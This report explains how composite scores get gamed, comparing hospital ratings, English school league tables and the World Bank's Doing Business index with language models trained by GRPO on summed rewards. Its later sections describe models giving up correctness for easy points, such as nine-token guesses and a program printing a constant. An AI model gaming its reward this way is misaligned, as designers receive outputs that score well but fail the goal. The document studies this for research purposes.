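# How optimizers game composite scores built from several separately measured goals

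## What a composite score is and what counts as gaming it

A composite score is one number that a rater computes from several separate measurements, or sub-scores. Governments rate hospitals and nursing homes this way, newspapers rank universities, and international bodies compare countries. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the OECD and the European Commission's research centre, cites a 2006 review that counted more than 160 composites. Developers of large language models use composites too. They train a model by scoring its outputs, and the score often adds points for correctness, format, length and style.

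Someone usually gains when a composite score rises. A well-rated hospital may attract patients or money, and training pushes a language model towards outputs that scored well. This report calls both the institution and the model "optimizers". Optimizers can often raise the score without serving the goals it stands for, which is called gaming the score. Institutions have had a long time to learn how to do this. *US News and World Report* has ranked American colleges since 1983, whereas language models have been trained on several rewards at once for a much shorter time. Whether the history of institutions can predict how models will behave depends on what the two kinds of score have in common.

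### Building a composite

Suppose a health ministry wants to rate three hospitals, Ashby, Burford and Carrow. Its goals are for patients to survive surgery, avoid long waits in the emergency department, and leave satisfied. It then picks a measurement for each goal, such as the share of surgical patients alive after thirty days, the average wait in minutes, and the average answer to a ten-point questionnaire. These measurements don't fully capture the goals. The thirty-day figure, for example, counts a patient who dies in the third month as a survivor. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* traces such gaps to practical limits. Raters have little time and finite resources, and they have to publish ratings before long-term outcomes are known.

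Percentages, minutes and questionnaire points can't be meaningfully added together, so the ministry converts all three to a common scale. The OECD handbook lists nine ways of doing so. Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest value from each hospital's value and divides by the difference between the highest and lowest. Multiplying the result by 100 gives a scale from 0 for the worst hospital to 100 for the best. The ministry reverses the scale for waiting times, since a short wait is good. A rater could also subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, to get a z-score. Another option is to sort the values into bands and give each band a fixed number of points. The choice of method changes how far each sub-score can move the total.

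The ministry then sets weights, half for survival and a quarter each for waiting and satisfaction, and adds up:

composite = 0.5 × survival + 0.25 × waiting + 0.25 × satisfaction

An aggregation rule is a formula that combines sub-scores into a total. The simplest is a weighted sum, but a rater could also multiply the sub-scores together, as in a geometric mean, or count only the lowest one.

| Hospital | Survival (points) | Wait (points) | Questionnaire (points) | Composite |
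|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 98% (100) | 90 min (0) | 7 (50) | 62.5 |
| Burford | 96% (50) | 60 min (50) | 6 (0) | 37.5 |
| Carrow | 94% (0) | 30 min (100) | 8 (100) | 50 |

Finally, the ministry may convert the totals into star grades, with three stars for 60 points or more, two for 40 or more, and one for anything lower. Ashby gets three stars, Carrow two and Burford one.

Carrow loses the most surgical patients and still beats Burford, because in a weighted sum a surplus on one sub-score offsets a deficit on another. The OECD handbook points out that raters tend to think of weights as statements of importance, when they work as rates of exchange between sub-scores. If the ministry keeps the end points of its scales fixed, one percentage point of survival is worth 12.5 composite points, and so is half an hour of waiting. The formula therefore equates thirty minutes in a waiting room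 with one death in every hundred operations, even if nobody at the ministry ever decided that it should.

Real composites can also make very different profiles look practically equal. Johnes (2018), in *University rankings*, looked at two neighbours in a British league table that combines ten measurements. The university in 53rd place came top for graduate prospects and near the bottom for student satisfaction, while the one in 54th place was among the top five for spending on academic services and near the bottom for spending on facilities. No statistical method removes judgement from the choice of weights. Even equal weighting, which most composites use, is a judgement about what matters.

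### Training a language model on a composite

A language model chooses its output partly by chance. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs, a judge (a program or another model) gives each one a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward outputs less likely. The process then repeats.

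What counts as high-scoring is a matter of comparison. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a widely used method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and each output receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a judge gives one point for a correct answer and one for a short answer. It scores a group of four outputs, and their rewards have a mean of 1 and a population standard deviation of 0.71.

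| Output | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right and short | 2 | +1.41 |
| Right but long | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | −1.41 |

Training makes the short, correct answer more likely and the long, wrong one less likely. It treats the long, correct answer and the short, wrong one the same, and doesn't directly make either more or less likely.

The advantage is a z-score, the same calculation that raters apply to hospitals. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage depends entirely on an output's value relative to its peers, which are the other outputs for the same prompt. A university's place in a league table is relative in much the same way. Raters normally scale each sub-score before adding them up, whereas GRPO in its usual form adds first and scales the sum.

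*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) illustrates the scale on which this happens. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero using a reward with two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning between prescribed tags. Over 10,400 steps, DeepSeek sampled 16 outputs for each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million outputs in total. The model's accuracy on a well-known mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

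Rewarding correctness alone can produce answers that are correct but hard to use. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its writing was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese in the same passage. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a sub-score for the share of words in the intended language. Users also want other things from an answer. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chipmaker NVIDIA, lists efficiency, safety and coherence among the preferences that developers now turn into rewards, and describes the standard practice as summing all the rewards and applying GRPO to the total. Developers may also score length, because long reasoning takes more computing time. Some state the weights explicitly, as *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) does with one coefficient each for correctness, length and formatting. Correctness is then normally the primary goal and the rest are auxiliary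 goals, but the sum distinguishes them only by the size of their weights.

*Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) describes one such composite score. A correct answer to a mathematics problem earns 4.0 points, perfect formatting 1.5, and two other features of the presentation 1.0 each, for a maximum of 7.5. A correct answer with no reasoning tags or step markers earns 4.1, while a wrong answer with flawless presentation earns at least 3.0. The practitioner's account *What Broke & Why* (2026) says that a weighted sum is easy to reason about and tune, but that every component adds points whether or not the answer is correct.

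### Gaming, improvement and trade-offs

Burford has 37.5 points. It could hire emergency staff and cut the average wait from 60 minutes to 30, which would add 12.5 points and halve the time patients wait. Or it could post a clerk at the door who greets each arrival and stops the clock. If the recorded wait falls to 30 minutes, the composite again rises by 12.5 points, but nobody sees a doctor any sooner. Posting the clerk is gaming, which means raising the score while leaving the goals behind it unserved or worse served. Hiring staff is a real improvement, but both options bring Burford to 50 points, so the composite alone can't show which one it chose. Johnes describes the same ambiguity in universities, which can raise their graduation rates by teaching better or by lowering their standards.

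Deciding whether a score has been gamed requires comparing it with the true goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) makes this comparison precise for a proxy, which the optimizer works on, and the true reward, which its designers care about. The pair is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. The paper gives the example of a robot cleaning a house with three rooms, all equally valuable to the owner. If the robot earns points only for the attic, the pair is hackable because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. Awarding points for both the attic and the bedroom makes the pair not hackable, since the robot can no longer score higher by cleaning fewer rooms.

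Wrong weights can make a score gameable even when it includes every goal. Suppose the robot earns one point per room, while the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2. Equal weighting is still harmless here. But if the kitchen's value rises to 3, the robot earns more for the attic and bedroom together (two points) than for the kitchen (one point), even though the owner values the kitchen more (3 versus 2.5). For three yes-or-no goals, then, equal weights are safe until one goal is worth more than the other two combined.

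This safety disappears if the robot may behave randomly. The robot that earns points for the attic and bedroom could clean the attic every day, or it could clean the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten. The second routine earns 0.9 points a day instead of 1 but cleans 1.9 rooms instead of 1. Skalse and colleagues proved that once all random policies are allowed, every pair of measures is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Language models are random policies, so practically any composite reward is hackable in this sense. This is a weak claim, because it means only that some change of policy would raise the composite score while making the true goal worse. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test for composites, in which the policy that scores best on the composite must do worse on the true goal than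 some lower-scoring alternative.

They illustrate it with a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, which was asked for the remainder when 46 to the power 925 is divided by 21. After training on correctness alone, the model worked through the problem in 205 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave the right answer, 4. After training on correctness plus a point for staying under 200 tokens, it replied in 8 tokens with the answer 1. Under the combined score, each reply earns one point, the first for being correct and the second for being short. Over many questions, short replies score higher because a model can reliably earn the length point but will get some answers wrong.

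Trade-offs that the weights openly permit fall between improvement and gaming. Say Burford moves staff from its surgical ward to the emergency department, the wait falls from 60 minutes to 30, and survival slips from 96% to 95.5%. The composite gains 12.5 points from the shorter wait and loses 6.25 from the lower survival rate. If the weights reflect what the ministry wants, Burford has done what the ministry asked. The same move counts as gaming if the weights misstate the ministry's goal because it would never knowingly accept one more death per 200 operations for a shorter queue. DeepSeek's language sub-score is an easier case because the company measured a slight loss of performance, judged readable answers worth it, and kept the reward.

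Li and colleagues work out when a policy is hacking in a simple model with one hard primary goal, such as correctness, and one easy auxiliary goal, such as brevity. If only correctness matters, a policy that gives up on it to be brief is hacking whenever it had any chance of being right. If correctness matters nine times as much as brevity, giving up is hacking only when an honest attempt would have succeeded more than one time in nine. On harder problems, a quick wrong answer serves the designers' true goal better than an honest attempt.

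*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards, where the model follows the scoring rules and scores well but does badly on the intended goal, from flawed environments, where it exploits a bug in the test. Composite scores mostly raise the problem of flawed rewards, although the line between the two is not always clear.

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. In its popular version, a measure stops being a good one once people start treating it as a target.

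Goodhart's law is an adage, and it doesn't specify when a measure will stop tracking its goal or guarantee that it will. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the proxy and true reward rose together for a while before the true reward suddenly fell. They also cite a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing a hand-made proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings.

### From institutions to policies

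The case for using hospitals and universities to learn about AI models rests on the scoring formula. If one sub-score is easy to raise and the aggregation rule lets it make up for one that is hard to raise, a dean and a model in training have the same opportunity to game the composite. Economists worked out this logic for human employees decades ago, and Wang and Huang (2026) apply it to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They assume only that the model behaves as if it maximized some mixture of the measured score and the designers' real goal, not that it wants anything. They think researchers can test this assumption by watching how the model divides its effort as its budget and the effort needed to raise each score change.

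*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares designing rewards to writing contracts. People cannot write a contract that covers every contingency, because they fail to foresee some, find others too costly to draft, and cannot verify the rest. Reward designers face similar limits, so the paper describes a mismatch between reward and goal as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

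Gaming that comes from how a composite score is calculated should therefore appear in both settings, but gaming that depends on reading the rules or weighing the risk of getting caught may not.

GRPO can reinforce only outputs that the policy happens to produce, whereas a hospital manager can read the formula, then work out and adopt a trick that no hospital has ever tried. If the right, short answer in the earlier group of four is replaced with a second wrong, short one, the rewards become 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the three outputs with a point each get an advantage of +0.58. Two of those three are wrong. Nothing in the group pushes the policy towards answers that are both right and short, although these would earn the most.

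*DeepSeekMath* gives some evidence for this limit. After reinforcement learning, the majority vote over many of the model's samples was right more often, but the samples were no more likely to include at least one right answer. Training apparently made good answers more frequent without adding new ones. If the same is true of tricks, a policy should miss clever ones that never come up by chance and learn crude ones that do. The contrast is probably weaker for models that reason in writing before they answer, because such a model can write down a guess about how the judge works, and training will reinforce the guess if the answer scores well.

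Managers can also lose their careers for falsifying waiting times, and a nurse may refuse to record a false time. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that law and custom fill the gaps in human contracts, so people often know what a badly drafted rule was supposed to mean. Nothing fills the gaps in a reward function unless somebody builds it. A policy has no career to protect, and the risk of exposure doesn't deter it unless the reward includes a penalty for being caught. Institutions may therefore stop short of tricks that a policy would exploit as far as possible.

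A policy can game a composite score without intending to. Each update makes high-scoring outputs slightly more probable, and thousands of updates can produce behaviour that would look like scheming if a hospital manager did it. It still counts as gaming because the definition compares outcomes regardless of motive. Policies also get feedback far more often than hospitals do. A hospital with an annual rating gets ten rounds of feedback in a decade, while R1-Zero went through 10,400 steps in a single training run.

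## Where effort goes when sub-scores are added together

An optimizer with limited time, staff or computing power has to choose which sub-scores to raise. When the rater adds the sub-scores together, we can predict the optimizer's choice with simple arithmetic, and it may put no effort into the most heavily weighted goal.

### The arithmetic of a weighted sum

Suppose the health ministry now weights survival at 0.5, waiting at 0.3 and satisfaction at 0.2. A new hospital, Dunmore, opens with zero points on all three and has ten nurses to assign. Each nurse on the surgical ward adds 5 survival points, each nurse in the emergency department adds 10 waiting points, and each nurse who sits with patients and answers their questions adds 20 satisfaction points. No sub-score can go above 100.

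What a nurse adds to the composite is the weight multiplied by the points gained:

composite points per nurse = weight × sub-score points per nurse

| Sub-score | Weight | Points per nurse | Composite points per nurse | Nurses assigned | Sub-score reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Waiting | 0.3 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 50 |
| Satisfaction | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 5 | 100 |

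Dunmore gets its highest composite score by assigning nurses to satisfaction first. Five nurses raise satisfaction to its cap, and the other five go to the emergency department. The composite is then 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 35. Sending all ten nurses to the surgical ward would raise survival to 50, but the composite would be only 25.

No other assignment scores above 35. Moving a nurse from emergency to surgery gains 2.5 points but loses 3, and moving one from satisfaction to surgery gains 2.5 but loses 4. The same argument works for any number of goals, as long as each unit of effort adds a constant number of points. The optimizer should then rank the sub-scores by weight times gain and fill each one to its cap before starting on the next.

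The ministry might try to bring nurses back to surgery by giving survival more weight. Suppose it keeps the weights on waiting and satisfaction in their three-to-two ratio. Raising the survival weight from 0.50 to 0.54 moves no nurses. At 0.55, a nurse adds 2.75 composite points in surgery and 2.70 in the emergency department, so five nurses move at once. At 0.62, a nurse also adds more points in surgery than by working on satisfaction, so all ten work in surgery. Survival then reaches 50 points, but waiting and satisfaction get zero, leaving two neglected goals instead of one.

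With weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, a nurse would add 2.86 points wherever Dunmore assigned them. Dunmore would then have no reason to choose or avoid a balanced staffing plan.

These sudden jumps come from assuming that the tenth nurse adds as much as the first, but returns usually diminish. If the first nurse adds 5, 10 or 20 points as before, but each sub-score grows with the square root of the number of nurses, Dunmore's best plan under the original weights puts 2 nurses' worth of time into survival, 2.9 into waiting and 5.1 into satisfaction. Survival, which has half the weight, now gets some effort, but still the least.

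Dunmore started from nothing, so only the gains mattered. An established hospital must also consider what it would lose by moving a nurse away. With constant returns, removing a nurse loses exactly as many composite points as adding that nurse gained. The sub-scores that add the fewest points per unit of effort are therefore also the ones where the hospital loses the fewest points by moving effort elsewhere.

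Diminishing returns break this link, because the points gained or lost by shifting effort depend on how much effort a goal already gets. In the square-root case, a hospital gains 4 composite points from its first satisfaction nurse, but one that already has nine would lose only 0.7 by moving one elsewhere. Language models usually start reinforcement learning with some ability at the task, so their sub-scores can fall as well as rise.

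### Paying for one task out of several

The same competition for effort arises when employers pay for performance. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so few employment contracts reward measured performance. They pointed to the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing so they could focus on the basic skills on the test.

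In the model, a worker divides attention between two tasks, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a rate for each unit of measured output. Because an hour is equally burdensome on either task, the worker will do both only if they pay equally. If the employer can't measure one task, its rate is zero, so the other rate must also be zero for the worker to do both. A fixed wage alone can therefore be best even when the employer can measure one of the tasks well.

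Holmstrom and Milgrom prove, for the case of a builder renovating a house, that a fixed fee works better than any bonus or penalty for speed. The owner wants both careful work and prompt completion, but only promptness can be measured. A job done with no care is worthless. The builder enjoys the work enough to put in a certain number of hours without extra pay, and under a fixed fee divides those hours between the two goals as the owner asks. Any bonus for speed, however small, leads the builder to put all the effort into speed, which makes the job worthless. A penalty for speed makes the builder neglect the deadline and work less overall.

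The result softens when the tasks affect each other's cost in other ways. Where task 1 is measurable and task 2 isn't, the best pay rate for task 1 is a fraction with this numerator:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from slightly more effort on tasks 1 and 2. C₁₂ is how much working on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the cost of further effort on task 2 rises as the worker does more of it. If teaching grammar leaves less energy for teaching reasoning, C₁₂ is positive and the best pay rate for grammar falls, possibly below zero. If it makes reasoning easier to teach, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should pay more for grammar than grammar alone is worth.

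Some business practice fits the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned branches typically got no bonus for sales or profit. Strong rewards for selling are less dangerous with franchisees because they own the business and bear the loss if it loses value. Factories that pay by the piece also tend to monitor quality carefully. However, this evidence comes from existing contracts and may have other explanations. For example, owners may avoid completion bonuses because they keep changing the design.

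### Which kinds of effort a formula can produce

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) asked in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* whether any formula could produce the effort that the rater wants. The rater sees only the sub-scores, and the optimizer has a fixed budget of effort.

One example is a teacher who grades a test and homework. Students can cheat on the test, copy the homework from the internet, or study, which improves both. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to each. If only the test counts, an hour of cheating earns 3 points and an hour of studying earns 2. If the test and the homework each count for half, an hour of studying still earns 2 points, but an hour of cheating or copying earns only 1.5. With these numbers, studying earns the most whenever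 the test's weight is between one third and two thirds.

Adding a sub-score can reduce gaming if honest effort raises several sub-scores at once and each shortcut raises only one. This condition didn't hold at Dunmore, where each nurse improved only one sub-score.

Weights can't rescue every case. If an hour of studying adds only 1 point to each piece of work, a student can get the same result from twenty minutes of cheating and twenty minutes of copying, with twenty minutes left to push the grade higher. The teacher can make studying the best choice only if

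(test points from studying ÷ test points from cheating) + (homework points from studying ÷ homework points from copying) ≥ 1

The sum is 4/3 in the first case and 2/3 in the second. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved more generally that if a mixture of other actions takes less effort than honest work and leaves every sub-score at least as high, no formula that rewards higher sub-scores will lead to honest work. If no such mixture exists, some weighted sum will. A more elaborate formula can't succeed where every weighted sum fails, so in that case the rater has to change the measurements or make the shortcuts harder.

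"Produce" is meant weakly here, since an allocation only has to tie for the highest composite score. At weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, an even split of Dunmore's nurses gets the highest score, but so does putting all ten in surgery. Scoring the hospital by its lowest sub-score would break the tie in favour of the even split.

The theorem also assumes that the rater knows how effort turns into points and that the optimizer chooses perfectly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to people who only partly understand the scoring rule or how their actions affect their scores.

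### English schools and easy qualifications

English school league tables are a good test of the theory because the government repeatedly changed how much each qualification counted. For years the headline figure was the share of pupils with at least five good passes at GCSE, the exams most pupils take at 16. Some vocational qualifications counted as several GCSEs. The intermediate GNVQ counted as four, so a pupil who had one needed only one GCSE to reach the target, as Barnard reported in *Schools lured by short cut to top exam scores*.

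The journalist Ross Clark found that one school spent four hours a week on its GNVQ in information technology, the same as on GCSE maths or English. For pupils who passed, an hour spent on the GNVQ earned four times as much credit as an hour spent on either GCSE.

The government later gave many more qualifications a GCSE value. A course in horse care could count as four GCSEs, according to Channel 4 News (2012). The government-commissioned *Review of Vocational Education* (Wolf, 2011) reports that pupils finishing this stage of school gained 1,882 vocationally related awards at GCSE level in the 2003/04 school year and 462,182 six years later.

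| Contribution to the share of pupils reaching the five-pass target | 2004/05 | 2009/10 |
|---|---|---|
| GCSEs alone | 51.7 | 56.3 |
| GCSEs in vocational subjects | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| GNVQs | 3.4 | 0 |
| BTECs, another vocational award | 0.1 | 10.2 |
| All other qualifications | 0.3 | 7.4 |
| Total (% of pupils) | 56.8 | 75.4 |

The total rose by 18.6 percentage points, of which GCSEs alone accounted for only 4.6. Full Fact's *Has there been a 40-fold increase in the number of vocational qualifications?* cautions that the abolition of GNVQs may explain some of the growth in other awards. It can't explain most of that growth, because GNVQs never contributed more than 4.1 points in these years, while BTECs and other qualifications reached 17.6.

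Wolf praised many vocational courses but concluded that schools were steering 14- to 16-year-olds into qualifications that closed off later options, for reasons unrelated to the pupils' interests. Many low-level vocational awards also did not help pupils in the labour market. A rise in vocational courses could still be good for pupils who do badly in academic ones.

Schools had put effort into vocational courses because of the points they earned. From 2014, the government counted no qualification as more than one GCSE and allowed at most two non-GCSEs per pupil. Schools mostly responded by entering pupils for more GCSEs and fewer alternatives, according to the research group FFT Education Datalab. Tes reported that the average number of GCSEs among lower-attaining pupils rose from 5.2 in 2013 to 6.2 in 2014.

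After the reform, qualifications earned equal points but still took different amounts of teaching time. The next one to offer the same points for less teaching was the European Computer Driving Licence (ECDL), a certificate in using office software. It counted towards Progress 8, a newer measure that compares pupils' results with those of others who had the same attainment at the end of primary school. Ofsted's *Vocational qualifications, Progress 8 and gaming* (2018) sets out the formula, in which English and maths count double and schools add three results from a list of academic subjects and three from a wider list that included the ECDL. The certificate could therefore make up one tenth of the total.

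Schools could teach the ECDL, an IT qualification, in three days, whereas a GCSE took two years. Staufenberg, in *Fast-track ECDL IT qualification pass rate soars by 350%*, reported that the number of certificates rose from 26,250 to 117,200 in a year. According to FFT Education Datalab, almost one in five pupils finishing the GCSE stage of school in 2016 had entered for the ECDL. Schools Week reported that these pupils averaged the equivalent of an A in it, but below a C across their GCSEs.

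Staufenberg describes a school that entered 196 of its 228 pupils for both the ECDL and the GCSE in information technology. Every pupil who took the ECDL passed, but only 40% passed the GCSE. Skill in computing does not easily explain such different results in the same subject at the same school.

The government announced in March 2017, after concerns about gaming, that the ECDL would stop counting the following year, according to FFT Education Datalab's *Some MATs look to have been hit hard* (2018). Schools Week's *Progress 8 scores plummet at schools that used controversial ECDL qualification* reports that the average Progress 8 score of schools that had entered at least 90% of their pupils then fell from 0.20 to −0.04. These schools had been doing better than schools with similar pupils and were now doing slightly worse. Rearranging timetables may explain part of the drop, but its size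 suggests that the certificate had supplied much of their apparent advantage.

Weighting unequal tasks equally produced the same result as the earlier excessive weights. The theory predicts this, because effort depends on weight multiplied by gain. Likewise, a model trained on equally weighted rewards should improve most on the easiest one.

### Governments and the Doing Business index

The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a small or medium-sized firm. *Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), a report by an external review panel, describes how World Bank staff built the index. They scored 41 measurements from 0 to 100, averaged them into ten indicators, and averaged those into an overall score. Taxation was one indicator with four equally weighted parts, so a country that went from worst to best on the number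 of tax payments a firm makes each year would gain 2.5 points out of 100.

Local experts judged how the rules would affect an imaginary firm that followed all of them. A government could gain points by simplifying a procedure on paper, whether or not real firms noticed. Alfaro and colleagues cite a comparison of the index with surveys of actual businesses. Across countries, the two measures of the time needed to start a firm were almost uncorrelated. The surveys asked slightly different questions, but a correlation that low means the score was a poor guide to firms' experience.

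Governments cared a great deal about the World Bank's Doing Business ranking. In 2006 King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia declared that he wanted the country in the top ten by 2010. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) recount this in *The Power of Ranking* and conclude that states choose reforms strategically to improve their position. Global Issues' *With the World Bank's Doing Business Out of Business* (2021), a first-hand account, describes governments treating a good ranking as an end in itself.

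Alfaro and colleagues report that some governments made constructive reforms, while others adjusted minor technicalities with little effort or rejected sound advice from World Bank experts because it would hurt their score. They also cite a review of a decade of reforms that made it easier for very small firms to register. Most of these reforms increased the number of registered firms only modestly, if at all.

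The evidence that effort follows points is weaker here than for English schools. A government that speeds up company registration may want both a better ranking and more companies, and there was no sudden change in the weights that would help us tell the two motives apart.

Some people changed the data because it was easier than changing the law. In a 2020 internal audit, nine of the fifteen Doing Business staff said they had been pressured to manipulate data, and eight of the nine had complied. The changes dropped Azerbaijan out of the ten most improved countries and favoured Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and China. The Bank was also selling advice on improving scores to customers including China and Saudi Arabia. A law firm examined the changes in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021).

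The World Bank (2021) discontinued the index on 16 September 2021. Alfaro and colleagues had advised it to keep publishing most of the separate indicators but to drop the total and the ranking. *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, by the Bank's own Independent Evaluation Group, advises against making such indicators the explicit objective of reform projects.

### Is following the weights gaming?

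A school that entered every pupil for the ECDL could say that it was only following the rules, because the government had decided that the certificate was worth as much as a GCSE in art. On this view, the optimizer is following the weights it was given, and any fault lies with whoever set them.

The defence may be correct for Dunmore. As with Burford's transfer of surgical staff, that depends on whether the weights match the ministry's priorities. If they do, and the points reflect what patients experience, the staffing plan that scores 35 serves the ministry better than the one that scores 25, even though it neglects the goal with the largest weight.

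Kleinberg and Raghavan also reject the idea that all effort aimed at a score is gaming. They quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who lists seven kinds of test preparation. The list starts with the three that supporters of testing want, which are working harder, working more effectively and teaching more. It ends with cheating, and reallocating time between subjects is in the middle. Whether reallocation does harm depends on what pupils lose by it.

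A rater's reaction to the results is some evidence of what it wanted, although its goals can also change. The Labour government gave vocational courses GCSE values so that schools would not be discouraged from offering them. A Conservative-led government then cut those values, perhaps because it had different goals. The ECDL is a clearer case, since Conservative-led governments both counted it and removed it. In between, the education department warned that it would be "extremely disappointed" if any organisation was urging schools to choose courses merely to game the system.

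Schools could obey every rule and still game the score, because pupils who earned an A for three days' work hadn't learned what an A at GCSE normally represents. Whether the schools are to blame matters less to a rater than finding what is wrong with the score. New weights may be enough if the current ones don't match the rater's priorities. But if a sub-score overstates what people have achieved, reweighting can only make it count for less, so the rater needs a better measurement.

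## How trained models give up the hard goal for the easy ones

Dunmore raised its easiest sub-score to the cap and then moved on to the next. If the same arithmetic applies to a language model trained on a sum of equally weighted rewards, the easiest reward should rise first. The hard one should stall, or fall if both compete for the same resource, such as answer length. Once the easy reward reaches its maximum, training should start to improve the hard one, because only that can still raise the total.

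In experiments from 2025 and 2026, rewards for the easy goals rose first, and the reward for the hard goal often fell. Models that had given up the hard goal seldom returned to it, even when they had no more easy points to gain.

### One hard goal and one easy one

Li and colleagues also analyse a case simple enough to solve exactly. A policy can produce three kinds of output for one prompt. Useless output earns nothing. Easy output, such as a bare guess, always earns the auxiliary reward. Hard output, such as a worked solution, can earn the primary reward but sometimes doesn't.

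Compatibility (η) is the probability that an output meets both goals. The success rate (ρ) is the probability that a hard output meets the primary goal, given that it doesn't meet both. Suppose η is 0.1, ρ is 0.9, and each reward is worth one point.

| Output | Chance of primary reward | Chance of auxiliary reward | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | η = 0.10 | 1 | 1.10 |
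| Hard | η + (1 − η)ρ = 0.91 | η = 0.10 | 1.01 |

The easy output comes out ahead, although it meets the primary goal only 10% of the time and the hard one does so 91% of the time. In general its lead is

(1 − η) × (1 − ρ) × (credit for meeting one goal − credit for meeting neither)

which here is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09. The lead vanishes only if hard outputs never fail or if every output meets both goals. The formula holds for a plain sum, and for any other rule that gives the same credit for either goal alone, more than for neither and no more than for both.

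Li and colleagues proved that easy outputs come to dominate from any starting point. Their higher average reward alone doesn't guarantee this, because a policy may start with very few easy outputs to learn from. But raising an output's reward never lowers its advantage, so easy outputs have a higher average advantage than hard ones at every stage. Useless outputs do worse than easy ones and gradually disappear. Advantages within a group add up to zero, so once only easy and hard outputs remain, the easy ones must be above zero on average and the hard ones below. Training then shifts probability from hard outputs to easy ones until the hard ones have almost none left.

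This can look like progress early in training. Li and colleagues started one calculation with a policy whose outputs were 50% useless, 45% hard and 5% easy. Hard outputs became more common at first, because the policy tried them often and they scored higher than the useless ones. Then the easy outputs displaced them. If the designers value correctness nine times as much as brevity, the policy ends up scoring 0.19 on their true goal, whereas always choosing the hard output would have scored 0.83.

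The takeover took more than 10,000 updates in this example, so a real run might end before it happened. The proof also follows the average update, ignoring sampling noise, and holds ρ fixed, whereas real models get better at hard tasks. That improvement would shrink the easy outputs' advantage but not reverse it. If hard outputs never failed, neither kind would have an advantage, and whichever started out more common would take over.

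### Short answers and fast programs

Li and colleagues tested the prediction mainly on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, open models from Alibaba with about 1.7 and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained each model for 500 steps, either on correctness alone or on correctness plus one auxiliary reward of equal weight.

The auxiliary point went to answers under 200 tokens in mathematics and to programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds in programming. A model could earn this point as well as the one for correctness, since some correct answers are short and some correct programs are fast. Two other rewards were deliberately perverse. One went to any negative final answer, though only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. The other went to any program that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did.

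The table shows pass@4, the share of new problems that a model solves at least once in four attempts.

| Model and auxiliary reward | Before training | Correctness alone | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, short answer | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3-4B, short answer | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.220 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, negative answer | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3-4B, negative answer | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.041 |
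| Qwen3-1.7B, fast program | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.096 |
| Qwen3-4B, fast program | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.350 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 3 ms program | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-4B, 3 ms program | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.108 |

Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 310 tokens per mathematics answer after training on correctness alone, and nine after training with the brevity point added. The model trained on both still had a much higher composite score for correctness and brevity over single attempts, at 1.21 points out of 2 compared with 0.70 for the model trained on correctness alone.

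The same thing happened when models wrote programs. Adding the point for speed cut the average running time of Qwen3-4B's programs from 486 to 63 milliseconds, but the model solved two fifths fewer problems than it did without that point. One program from the smaller model printed a constant without reading its input.

In every row but one, the model was no better after training on the sum than before. The exception is Qwen3-4B with the brevity reward. Its answers before training averaged 497 tokens, so the 512-token limit probably cut many of them off, and a nine-token guess did better than an unfinished solution.

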